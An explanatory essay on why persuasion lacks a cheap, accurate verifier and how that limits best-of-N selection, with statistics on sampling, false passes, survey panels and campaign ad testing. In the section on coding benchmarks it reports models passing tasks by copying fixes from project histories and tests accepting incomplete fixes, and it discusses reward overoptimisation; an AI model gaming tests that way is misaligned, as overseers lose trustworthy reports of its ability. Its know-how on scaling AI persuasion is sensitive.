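# Why persuasion lacks a reliable verifier, and what that means for test-time scaling

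## What a verifier does, and why persuasion seems to lack one

Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a language model answers, without retraining the model. It works well in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof line by line and reject it at the first false step, so a model can write many proofs and keep one that passes. There is no comparable check for an appeal to a voter to change her mind about a tax, because the text doesn't show whether it will persuade her. Asking her afterwards gives only weak evidence, since she may say she was persuaded to be polite, or may have been about to change her mind anyway.

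A verifier, in the broad sense common in this field, is any procedure that scores a candidate output for success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) lists unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the correct one), majority votes among a model's own answers, other language models acting as judges, and reward models, which learn from past outcomes to predict how good an output is. All of these make mistakes. A survey panel that rates a campaign message also fits the definition, so persuasion does have verifiers. It is unclear whether any of them is accurate enough, and cheap enough, to use many times for a single answer.

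### Two ways to spend computation on an answer

A model can use extra computation to reason for longer before it answers, writing out intermediate steps and trying an approach it may later drop. Or it can write many complete answers, which a verifier scores, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated sampling, search and tool use as forms of test-time scaling. Search often selects among unfinished answers in a similar way.

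Longer reasoning needs no outside check at the moment of answering, but best-of-N gains nothing without one. A random pick from sixteen appeals is no better, on average, than a single appeal. Iyengar writes the success of best-of-N as the probability that at least one candidate is right, times the probability that the verifier picks a right one when it exists. Drawing more samples raises the first probability but doesn't make the verifier better at finding a right candidate.

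Majority voting, an easy way to verify answers in mathematics, can't be used for persuasive letters. It works because many separate attempts can arrive at the same number, but no two letters are the same, so there are no matching answers to count.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Researchers measure persuasion by randomly assigning people either to read an appeal for a tax or to join a control group that doesn't, then asking everyone whether they support the tax. If 54% of the readers and 48% of the control group do, the persuasive effect is 6 percentage points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it leaves the appeal as the only systematic difference between the groups.

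The result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show how the appeal affected any one person. A six-point gain in support for the tax could mean that six people in a hundred changed sides, or that ten moved towards the tax and four moved away from it. No experimenter can observe the same person both with and without the appeal, so its effect on that person stays unknown even after the experiment. Asking people before and after helps somewhat, but their answers also change for reasons unrelated to the appeal.

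This makes the check poorly suited to best-of-N. A proof checker can test a single proof, while a controlled experiment measures an appeal's average effect over many listeners. Comparing sixteen appeals therefore requires sixteen groups of listeners, plus a control group.

### Five properties of a task that is easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties: objective truth (everyone agrees what a good solution is), speed (a check takes seconds), scalability (many checks can run at once), low noise (results closely track solution quality), and continuous reward (it is easy to rank many solutions by quality). Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have all of these properties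 except continuous reward.

Success at persuasion is more objective than one might expect. Whether support for a tax rose by six points is a matter of fact, unlike whether an essay is beautiful. But people can agree on the result only once they have settled whose opinion counts, what question to ask, and how long after the conversation to ask it. Those choices can reverse how two appeals rank, since an appeal that wins over students may put off pensioners.

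Persuasion is slow to verify. A listener needs minutes to read and respond, and if their change of mind is supposed to last until an election, nobody can check that it did until the election. Wei gives a novel diet as an example of a task that is harder to verify than to attempt, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it would take years. A campaign message is more like the diet than like a sudoku, his standard example of a puzzle that is slow to solve and trivial to check.

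How well testing scales depends on the use. Large experiments are possible. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. But while a developer can run one checker on a million proofs for little more than the price of the electricity, a clean test of each new appeal needs fresh people, because someone who has just heard fifteen arguments for the tax is no longer the listener the sixteenth is meant to persuade. A campaign with a single message for a mass audience can try it on a panel before sending it out. A chatbot in the middle of a conversation has one listener, who will hear only one of the sixteen replies it might have given.

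Persuasion probably does worst on noise. Opinions vary far more between people than any one message is likely to shift them, so a small panel's result depends mostly on who happened to be on it. Research on human preferences in general faces the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton describe the expense of human labels as a major obstacle, because accurate estimates require many labels and small effects require even more. They avoided the problem by using a fixed reward model in place of people.

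That leaves continuous reward, where persuasion has an advantage over mathematics, at least in theory, because its effects come in degrees. Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a continuous score, and a persuasive effect in percentage points is such an average. But the ranking is only as good as the averages behind it, so the advantage counts for little until someone pays for the listeners needed to measure them.

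### The argument that persuasion will lag

Some people conclude from this that AI systems will stay weak at persuasion. Their argument appears more often in online forums than in papers, and is roughly as follows.

1. Current AI systems get almost no practice at influencing people directly. They learn about people from text, and from reward models and training environments built on human preferences. That can teach a model to predict what people do and believe. It does not teach the model how to act on a person and get a result.
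2. To practise, a model would need either large numbers of hired people or a proxy that scales, such as other AI systems playing the listener.
3. Hired people would be extremely expensive, and good proxies probably do not exist.
4. So AI systems will continue to have poor social skills, persuasion among them, even when they are very advanced in other respects.

A blunter version of the argument, based only on measurement, is that developers have no scalable way to tell how persuasive a given reply was. They therefore cannot train a model step by step towards more persuasive replies, and the initial training on text does not teach the skill by itself. On this view, reach on social media is no substitute for a measure of persuasion, because a post can spread widely without changing anyone's mind.

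The premise about cost and proxies is a guess, as its proponents acknowledge. They also concede that the conclusion fails if social skill comes with general intelligence, or if a system can persuade without much social skill, for instance by knowing more than its listener. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026) that social skill does come with general intelligence. He says an advanced system would think faster than any human persuader, have more information, and notice every small reaction in its listener, and that merely combining the skills of many different humans would already put it ahead. This doesn't answer the point about measurement, but if he is right, that point matters less, because the skill would develop without anyone measuring it reply by reply.

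In the experiments Clark describes, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and donations to charity. These results are hard to reconcile with the forecast that AI systems will be poor persuaders. They also rule out the strongest reading of the blunter version, that nobody can measure persuasiveness at scale. They are still consistent with a weaker reading, that researchers can measure a system's average persuasiveness over thousands of conversations but can't reliably score each of sixteen candidate replies to one person, which is what selection requires.

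People are already trying proxies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) turns existing datasets of people persuading one another into environments where a model can practise. It then uses reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards attempts that scored well. A higher score in such an environment is a gain on the proxy, and the sceptics doubt that it carries over to live listeners. Companies whose chatbots talk to the public every day may also have a source of practice that premise 2 leaves out.

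Both versions of the argument are about training, and so is Wei's law. A developer who pays for a year of experiments to train a model pays once and spreads the cost over every later conversation. At test time, selecting among candidates means paying for the check again with each answer, unless a learned judge replaces people. In this respect, the missing verifier should hurt selection at test time more than it hurts training. But it would cap test-time scaling altogether only if extra computation helped persuasion solely through selection, and longer reasoning might produce a better appeal without any check.

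### How much selection can add

For selection itself, a little statistics gives the size of the gain. Suppose a model writes N appeals whose true persuasive effects follow a normal distribution. Call its standard deviation σ, the candidate spread. A verifier scores the appeals, and its scores, also normally distributed, correlate with the true effects at ρ, which measures the verifier's accuracy: 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a useless one. If scores and effects are jointly normal, an appeal that scores z standard deviations above the average has, on average, a true effect ρσz above the average. The top score among N lies m(N) standard deviations above the average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So the selection gain, the expected advantage of the chosen appeal over one picked at random, is

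gain = ρ × σ × m(N).

The values of m(N) are 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Taking a spread of 2 percentage points purely for illustration, the gains come out like this:

| Candidates (N) | Perfect verifier (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 pp | 1.0 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 16 | 3.5 pp | 1.8 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 100 | 5.0 pp | 2.5 pp | 1.3 pp |
| 1,000 | 6.5 pp | 3.2 pp | 1.6 pp |

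Noise alone does not cap the gain. As long as ρ stays the same as N grows, a noisy verifier multiplies every entry by a constant, and m(N) rises without limit. But a noisier verifier needs more candidates to reach the same gain, and a poor one can need so many that a modest gain becomes impractical. To match what a perfect verifier gets from 4 candidates, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs about 32, and one with ρ = 0.25 needs about 30,000.

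Even with a perfect verifier, generating more candidates would bring diminishing returns. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, going from 16 to 100 adds another 0.74, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, so each similar gain requires a larger multiple of the computation than the one before. This happens because persuasiveness is a matter of degree. An appeal can always be a little more persuasive, but better ones are increasingly rare. Proving a theorem is different because the task is done once the checker finds a correct proof among the N attempts.

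In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a curve of the same shape by a different method. They model the optimisation of a language model's answers as choosing among normally distributed rewards on imperfect information, and prove that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), where K measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would ordinarily produce. For best-of-N, K is conventionally taken to be log N − (N − 1)/N. With 1,000 candidates, this gives a limit of 3.44σ, just above the 3.24σ that the formula gives for a perfect verifier.

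The spread matters as much as the accuracy. If a model writes sixteen nearly identical letters, σ is near zero and no verifier can help. The formula covers only the gain from selection. If longer reasoning raises the average appeal, that gain is additional.

### Three things a cap could mean

The claim that the missing verifier "caps" persuasion could mean slower growth, a plateau or a reversal. These would look different on a graph that plots the average true effect of appeals at each verifier score. The formula assumes that this graph is a straight line.

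If the line is straight but shallow, growth is slower and never stops. This happens with plain random noise, and only a budget limits the growth.

A plateau appears if the line flattens at the top, so that appeals with very high scores are no better than those with high ones. This is clearest in tasks with right and wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a verifier sometimes passes wrong answers, resampling has an upper limit at any budget, because more samples don't make those false passes rarer. Iyengar gives the exact curve for a system that submits a random accepted candidate. The chance of success is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where N is the number of samples, s is the probability that a candidate passes and a is the probability that it is right and passes. Suppose one candidate in five is right, and the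 verifier passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Success is then 18% with one sample, 48% with four, and 69% with either sixteen or a thousand. For a system that submits the top-scoring candidate, Iyengar shows that the limit depends on how reliable the verifier is among the very highest scores, so a good average correlation doesn't guarantee that more samples will keep helping. In persuasion, a false pass might be an appeal that survey respondents praise but that doesn't change their opinions.

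Scarce data can also produce a plateau. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a judge learns from M comparisons, of which a fraction p bears on the case at hand, and the gain from selecting with it cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however strong the selection. Relevant comparisons may be scarce in persuasion, because what works on one listener may be poor evidence of what works on the next. But the limit falls slowly, from about 4.5σ with 10,000 relevant comparisons to about 3.3σ with 100. The paper's experiments support the general form. With between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain rose roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 99% of the variation for the smallest judge, and 95% after noise had flipped about a third of the labels. But a large reward model supplied all the comparisons and also defined the true reward.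 No people took part, so the result gives reason to expect this curve in persuasion but does not measure it there.

In a reversal, harder selection makes the true outcome worse while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this both when they trained a model against a reward model and when they used one for best-of-N selection, and called it overoptimisation. A judge of persuasion that rewards confidence might choose well among ordinary appeals but, given a thousand candidates, pick one so overbearing that it drives the listener away. Stroebl and colleagues describe a related downturn on coding tasks, where the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten once wrong submissions are penalised.

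A developer who knows where the peak lies can stop there, which turns a reversal into a plateau. Finding the peak requires true outcomes, but far fewer than scoring every candidate would. A few controlled experiments, each testing appeals chosen from a different number of candidates, could locate it roughly. The problem is harder when even the experiments measure the wrong thing, such as a change of opinion that fades by the following month.

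Which of the three applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a survey panel, a learned judge and a simulated listener. In each case, it depends on how accurate the scores are, what each score costs, and whether the scores stay accurate for the few highest-scoring candidates.

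## Mathematics and code: what sampling gains when answers can be checked

A proof is either valid or not, and a bug fix either works or doesn't, so sampling on these tasks follows a simple formula. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 63% chance of proving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

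The formula counts a success if at least one of the 500 proofs is valid, even if nobody can tell which one. A perfect checker accepts the valid proofs and rejects the rest, so the chance that the 500 include a valid proof is also the chance that the system returns one.

As the number of samples grows, majority voting settles on the answer the model gives most often. If the model gets an equation right 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 20% of the time, voting will almost certainly find the right answer given enough samples. But if the right answer comes up 1% of the time and one particular mistake 10%, a thousand samples will produce about 10 votes for the right answer and 100 for the mistake, and more samples will only make the wrong result more certain.

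### Sampling with and without a checker

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between these two situations. It defines coverage as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. The models it tested are long out of date, but the contrast doesn't depend on them.

SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. But repeated sampling did not help when a model lacked the necessary ability altogether. On a set of competitive programming problems, the Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000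 attempts each.

MATH, a collection of mathematics word problems, has no automatic checker that a system could use to pick its answer. Brown and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to select the correct one by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best selection result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

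A better reward model might have helped more. The researchers graded by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier school problems and found over 90% of it sound, so the text contained evidence that a more careful judge could have used. The text of a persuasive appeal gives a judge less evidence.

The 56% also applies only when whoever runs the model has the tests that decide whether a fix is right, as the benchmark's users do. A programmer with a new bug usually has to write those tests or ask a model to write them, and they may be worse than the benchmark's.

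### Training with and without verification

A developer might hope to avoid having to find a verifier by training a model to reason well at length and then trusting its single answer. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur et al., 2025) compares two approaches. One is imitation, which trains the model to copy successful chains of reasoning. The other uses scores for success, either to train the model by reinforcement learning or to guide a search among its answers.

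Their theorem shows that when both methods have the same budget of data and computation, imitation falls further behind as answers get longer. The gap in expected reward grows at least in proportion to √H, where H is the permitted length, so quadrupling the length doubles the lower bound on the gap. The gap can keep growing because reward here accumulates over the length of the answer, unlike a percentage of right answers, which cannot exceed 100.

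The proof assumes heterogeneity and anti-concentration. Heterogeneity means that the starting model's correct solutions to a problem differ widely, for example in length and style, so an imitator spends effort copying differences unrelated to correctness. Anti-concentration means that the model has a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its own average, since otherwise there are no better attempts for the scores to identify. If the correct solutions are all very similar, the guarantee no longer applies and imitation can be competitive. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the methods that used verification performed better, and their advantage grew with the budget.

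Persuasion plausibly meets both assumptions. Very different letters can win over the same reader, and some of a model's letters should be clearly better than its average. If the theorem carries over, a developer who can only imitate successful persuaders falls further behind one who can score attempts as models reason for longer. But Setlur and colleagues count learned reward models as verification, even though these models make errors. The theorem therefore compares having a score with having none, and a rough judge of persuasion might secure part of the advantage. The theorem also allows that an imitator may keep improving, but by less than it could with a score.

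### What computation adds without an outside checker

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested methods that use no outside checker. They generated over thirty billion tokens with eight open models, on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They took votes among only the shortest or only the longest of a model's chains of reasoning. They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps those the model itself rates most probable.

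Beam search did not improve with more computation, and often got worse. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the search kept more than two partial answers. Beam search uses the probability a model assigns to an answer as a proxy for correctness, and here searching harder for probable answers lowered accuracy.

Longer reasoning was more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. On easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 95% of the time with short reasoning and 72% with long reasoning. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 22% of the time with short reasoning and 45% with long reasoning. These figures compare chains of different lengths, so they don't show that forcing a model to write more would have the same effect. No method was best in every case, but with the best method for each type of model, accuracy kept rising with the compute budget.

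The gains came without a checker at the moment of answering, but two features of the set-up helped. First, the researchers had answer keys, which they needed to find out which method suited which model. Developers could do something similar for persuasion by running a few large experiments in advance. Second, every answer was a whole number up to 999 or a letter from A to D, which made voting possible, as it is not for written appeals.

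### How false passes create a cap

False passes limit how much resampling can help, and on hard problems that limit can be very low. Suppose the model with p = 1% has a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and pass, and about 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass. So only 100 of the 595 accepted answers are right, or about 17%, and drawing more samples doesn't change that rate. The table gives the success rate of a system that returns the first answer its checker accepts.

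| Attempts allowed | Perfect checker | Checker passes 0.1% of wrong answers | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 17% |
| 500 | 99% | 91% | 17% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% | 17% |

Whether a checker is good enough depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If the model were right half the time, a checker that passes the same 5% of wrong answers would leave 95% of accepted answers right. At p = 1%, wrong answers are so common that the 5% that pass outnumber the right ones. This limits test-time scaling, because people most want many samples on problems that the model rarely solves.

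Rejecting correct answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker rejected half the correct answers but never accepted a wrong one, sampling would still find a correct answer with about twice as many samples.

The cap should therefore be lowest for weak models, and Stroebl and colleagues found this on two sets of short Python exercises. They accepted programs that passed the exercises' ordinary tests, then checked them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests missed because they contained no decimals. For some weak models, accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so resampling could never raise those models to GPT-4o's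 accuracy.

When a wrong program was penalized at four times the value of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. The models solve easy problems in the first few attempts, which leaves mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. At low penalties, the best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama-3.1-70B, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

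Their theory is general, but their experiments cover only code checked by tests that people wrote. Iyengar's 2026 curve, given in the introduction, has since provided the exact cap for any pass rates. Neither work considers that repeating a check can help more with a panel of listeners than with a unit test. A wrong program that passes a test today will nearly always pass it tomorrow, so running the test again adds almost nothing. If the errors were independent, a second run would cut false passes from 5% to 0.25% and raise the share of passing answers that are right from 17% to 80%. A new panel contains different people, so some of its errors are independent, and a campaign can improve accuracy by paying for more listeners. More listeners won't correct an error that all panels share, such as a habit of praising letters that change nobody's mind.

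### How good the tests are in practice

Persuasion has some checks, and the checks for code are imperfect. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found many faulty tests in both.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since the audit selected problems that o3 had trouble with, but the faulty problems still number about 82, or 16% of the 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so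 working fixes without it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a team of engineers marked 34.1%. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because its own models compete on these benchmarks. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a separate audit of the full set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

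Most of these faults cause tests to reject correct solutions. That harms sampling less than accepting wrong ones, unless a test requires something nobody could guess, such as a particular name. In that case p is close to zero, and extra samples are just more guesses at the name. Brown and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024. In the programming contests they used, the reference solutions to 35 of 122 problems failed the problems' own tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same fix, so some fixes passed only on lucky runs.

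The cap comes from tests that accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI reports this as the main fault in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks according to the automated review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures may be low, because people are less likely to suspect a faulty test when a fix passes than when it fails. The leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed.

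Some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories, not because the tests were lax. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding this copying. A copied fix that works is a false pass when the goal is to measure ability, but the software's owner can still use it.

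Formal proof checkers are close to ideal verifiers. Unit tests can miss an input that breaks a program, but the checker for Lean, a language for writing computer-verifiable proofs, examines every step. Someone still has to state the theorem in Lean, and if they mistranslate it, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### The quality of the check and the form of the outcome

Persuasion is harder to check than proof, and it succeeds by degrees, whereas a proof is either valid or not. These two differences have separate effects, and making a program run faster involves only the second. A developer can time a hundred versions quickly and accurately, but speed comes in degrees, so choosing the fastest version brings the same kind of diminishing returns as choosing the best appeal.

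A checker's mistakes also do less harm when outcomes are a matter of degree. A false proof is worthless even if it is nearly correct. But an appeal that a panel rated highest purely by luck is still, on average, as good as any other the model writes, so a campaign that sends it out has wasted the money it spent on the panel but has not made its message worse.

A campaign could make persuasion a pass/fail task, like proving a theorem, by passing any appeal whose true effect is at least two standard deviations above the model's average. If effects follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of appeals pass, and by the formula for proofs, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing at least one. The difficulty is identifying it. If a test accepted every passing appeal and 5% of the others, only 32% of the appeals it accepted would be ones that pass, and a small panel of listeners would do worse.

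## Testing messages on people: noise and cost

The most direct verifier for persuasion is a randomised survey panel. A campaign with several drafts of a letter about a tax assigns each panel member at random to read one draft, asks everyone how much they support the tax, and sends out the draft whose readers reported the highest average support. The campaign doesn't need to know why a letter works, and the panel measures opinion directly, though only a few minutes after reading, but this method requires many people.

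### One person's answer

One reader's answer is very weak evidence of a draft's effect, because nobody knows what she would have said without reading the draft. Researchers can predict that from her earlier opinion, party and age, but the prediction will often be far off.

Suppose the gap between one reader's answer and a draft's true effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (pp), and the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp. One reader's answer then has a correlation of only 0.05 with the true effect of the draft she read. If one draft is 1 pp better than another and a single person reads each, the better draft gets the higher answer 51.4% of the time. To pick the better draft 95% of the time, a campaign would need about 2,200 readers per draft.

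### Dividing a panel among drafts

Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many readers. Suppose the campaign can afford 1,600 respondents and splits them equally over N drafts. Each draft's average then has an error of 20/√(1600/N), which is √N/2 points. The panel's accuracy as a verifier, ρ, is 1/√(1 + N/4), and the formula for the selection gain becomes

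gain = m(N) / √(1 + N/4),

with m(N) as before. The formula has no control group in it. Subtracting the control group's average lowers every draft's score by the same amount, so it can't change which draft wins. The campaign needs a control group only to learn whether the winner is better than sending nothing.

| Drafts (N) | Readers per draft | Accuracy (ρ) | True gain | Winner's apparent lead over the average draft |
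|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.82 | 0.46 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 4 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.73 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 8 | 200 | 0.58 | 0.82 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 16 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.79 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 32 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.69 pp | 6.2 pp |
| 64 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.57 pp | 9.7 pp |

The gain peaks at about nine drafts. After that, each extra draft leaves fewer readers to test the others, and the loss of accuracy outweighs the better chance of having an excellent draft. With 1,600 drafts and one reader for each, the gain would be 0.17 pp. The gain never falls below zero, and a campaign can avoid the decline by leaving most of its drafts untested, though the extra drafts are then of no use.

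In the last column the winner's score keeps climbing while its true advantage shrinks. At 64 drafts the winner looks almost ten points better than the average draft but is only about half a point better. The gap arises because the winner had a lucky set of readers. On a graph this would look like overoptimisation, but the drafts aren't exploiting a flaw in the panel. A statistician can correct for the luck by multiplying the apparent lead by ρ², which is 1/17 for 64 drafts. This gives the campaign a realistic estimate of its gain but doesn't help it find a better draft.

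Each tenfold increase in the number of respondents adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to the gain. With 16,000 respondents, the best plan is to test about 30 drafts, for a gain of 1.54 points, and with 160,000 it is to test about 150 drafts, for a gain of 2.26 points. With a perfect verifier, a tenfold increase in drafts alone would give about the same improvement.

### Testing in rounds

Splitting readers equally among drafts wastes readers on drafts that are already doing badly. Successive elimination tests drafts in rounds and drops the weakest after each one. Bandit algorithms adjust continuously, sending more new readers to the drafts that have scored well so far.

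A campaign with sixteen drafts can split the same 1,600 people across two rounds. In the first round, 50 people read each draft, and the campaign keeps the best four. In the second, another 200 people read each of those four, and the campaign picks the winner using the answers from both rounds. The expected gain is about 0.97 pp, against 0.79 pp for the equal split. An equal split over sixteen drafts would need about 2,750 respondents to match the two-round gain.

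Elimination helps most when there are too many drafts. With 64 drafts, 12 or 13 readers per draft in the first round, and the same second round, the gain is about 0.9 pp instead of 0.57. The campaign therefore no longer loses much by starting with so many drafts, though it doesn't gain anything either. Elimination takes longer, because the second round can't start until the first-round answers are in.

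### How much real campaign messages differ

These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread of 1 pp. The best evidence on the real spread comes from tests that campaigns ran for their own use. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The data covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and included every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not hide tests that came out badly.

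Respondents watched either an ad or a public service film on an unrelated topic, such as smoking, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The ads' scores differ partly by chance. The researchers calculated how large the chance differences should be in groups of a given size, then removed that part to estimate how much the true effects vary. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, applies the paper's spreads to the 1,600-person panel above, with the panel split equally among the best number of drafts.

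| Elections | Respondents per ad | Average effect | Spread of true effects (σ) | Best gain from 1,600 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.27 pp | 1.42 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 2020, below president | 348 | 1.18 pp | 0.47 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.85 pp | 0.34 pp | 0.1 pp |

The gain falls much faster than the spread because when the ads are more alike, picking the better one helps less and is also harder to do. Once noise dominates, halving the spread cuts the gain to about a quarter. The middle row is the least certain, since its confidence interval for the spread runs from zero to 0.85 pp. These ads came from 51 different campaigns, and sixteen letters from one language model could easily be more alike, although most of the spread remained when Hewitt and colleagues compared only ads within the same experiment.

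Small differences between ads can still justify the cost of testing. The spread in ads' effects was about half the average effect, so ads are commonly 50% better or worse than average. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce an ad, $2.50 for each test respondent, and $200 in advertising for each extra vote. The best plan was to spend 10 to 13% of the media budget on testing. Testing gained a campaign with $1 million 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without tests, and gained one with $5 million 15,197 on top of 25,000. The larger campaign gained proportionally more because it could afford more testing and then show the winning ad to more people.

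The simulation assumes that effects in the field are smaller than in surveys by the same proportion for every ad. The researchers know of no test of this assumption, which would be wrong if the effects of some ads fade faster than others. Four of the authors also had a financial interest in Swayable, though other members of the team did the analysis. Still, campaigns evidently think the tests are worth buying. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. The company claims in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* to have tested messages for most congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

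### Guessing instead of testing

A campaign could skip the panel if someone could recognise a persuasive message by reading it. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each ad for features that consultants and academics think important, such as its tone, who speaks, which emotion it tries to arouse and whether it gives new facts. Across 39 comparisons between elections, the only consistent and statistically significant association was that pushier ads did more to make viewers like the candidate in both sets of 2020 races. There was no such pattern for voting intentions.

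Together, the main features explained up to 32% of the variation in effects on voting intentions within one set of elections. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, as good as testing each draft on 200 readers in the panel example. A model based on these features would be a very cheap verifier if it kept working in later elections. But the researchers could fit it only after they had the results, and features that went with stronger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

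Professional experience doesn't seem to help much either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The study compared predictions from 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople with experimental results from 67,215 observations (abstract quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*). Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the professionals did no better than the public.

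Experts did better in studies of public health and other behaviour. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all the groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at picking the most effective interventions, while academics were better at picking out the failures. But the mask study covered only seven messages, and the study of political messages is much closer to what a campaign needs, so it is safest to treat expert judgement as a weak signal that varies by field.

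Even a weak signal can help if it screens drafts before a panel tests them. If a free judge with an accuracy of only 0.2 cuts 64 drafts to eight, and the 1,600 respondents then choose among those, the expected gain rises from 0.82 to about 1.1 pp. The extra drafts then add to the gain, provided the judge really is better than chance.

Another way to save money is to ask every respondent to rate how persuasive each draft is. Comparing ratings from the same person removes the effect of differences between people, so the test needs far fewer respondents. But the ratings measure only what people think is persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that approval of a message is often correlated with its persuasive effect, though making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes.

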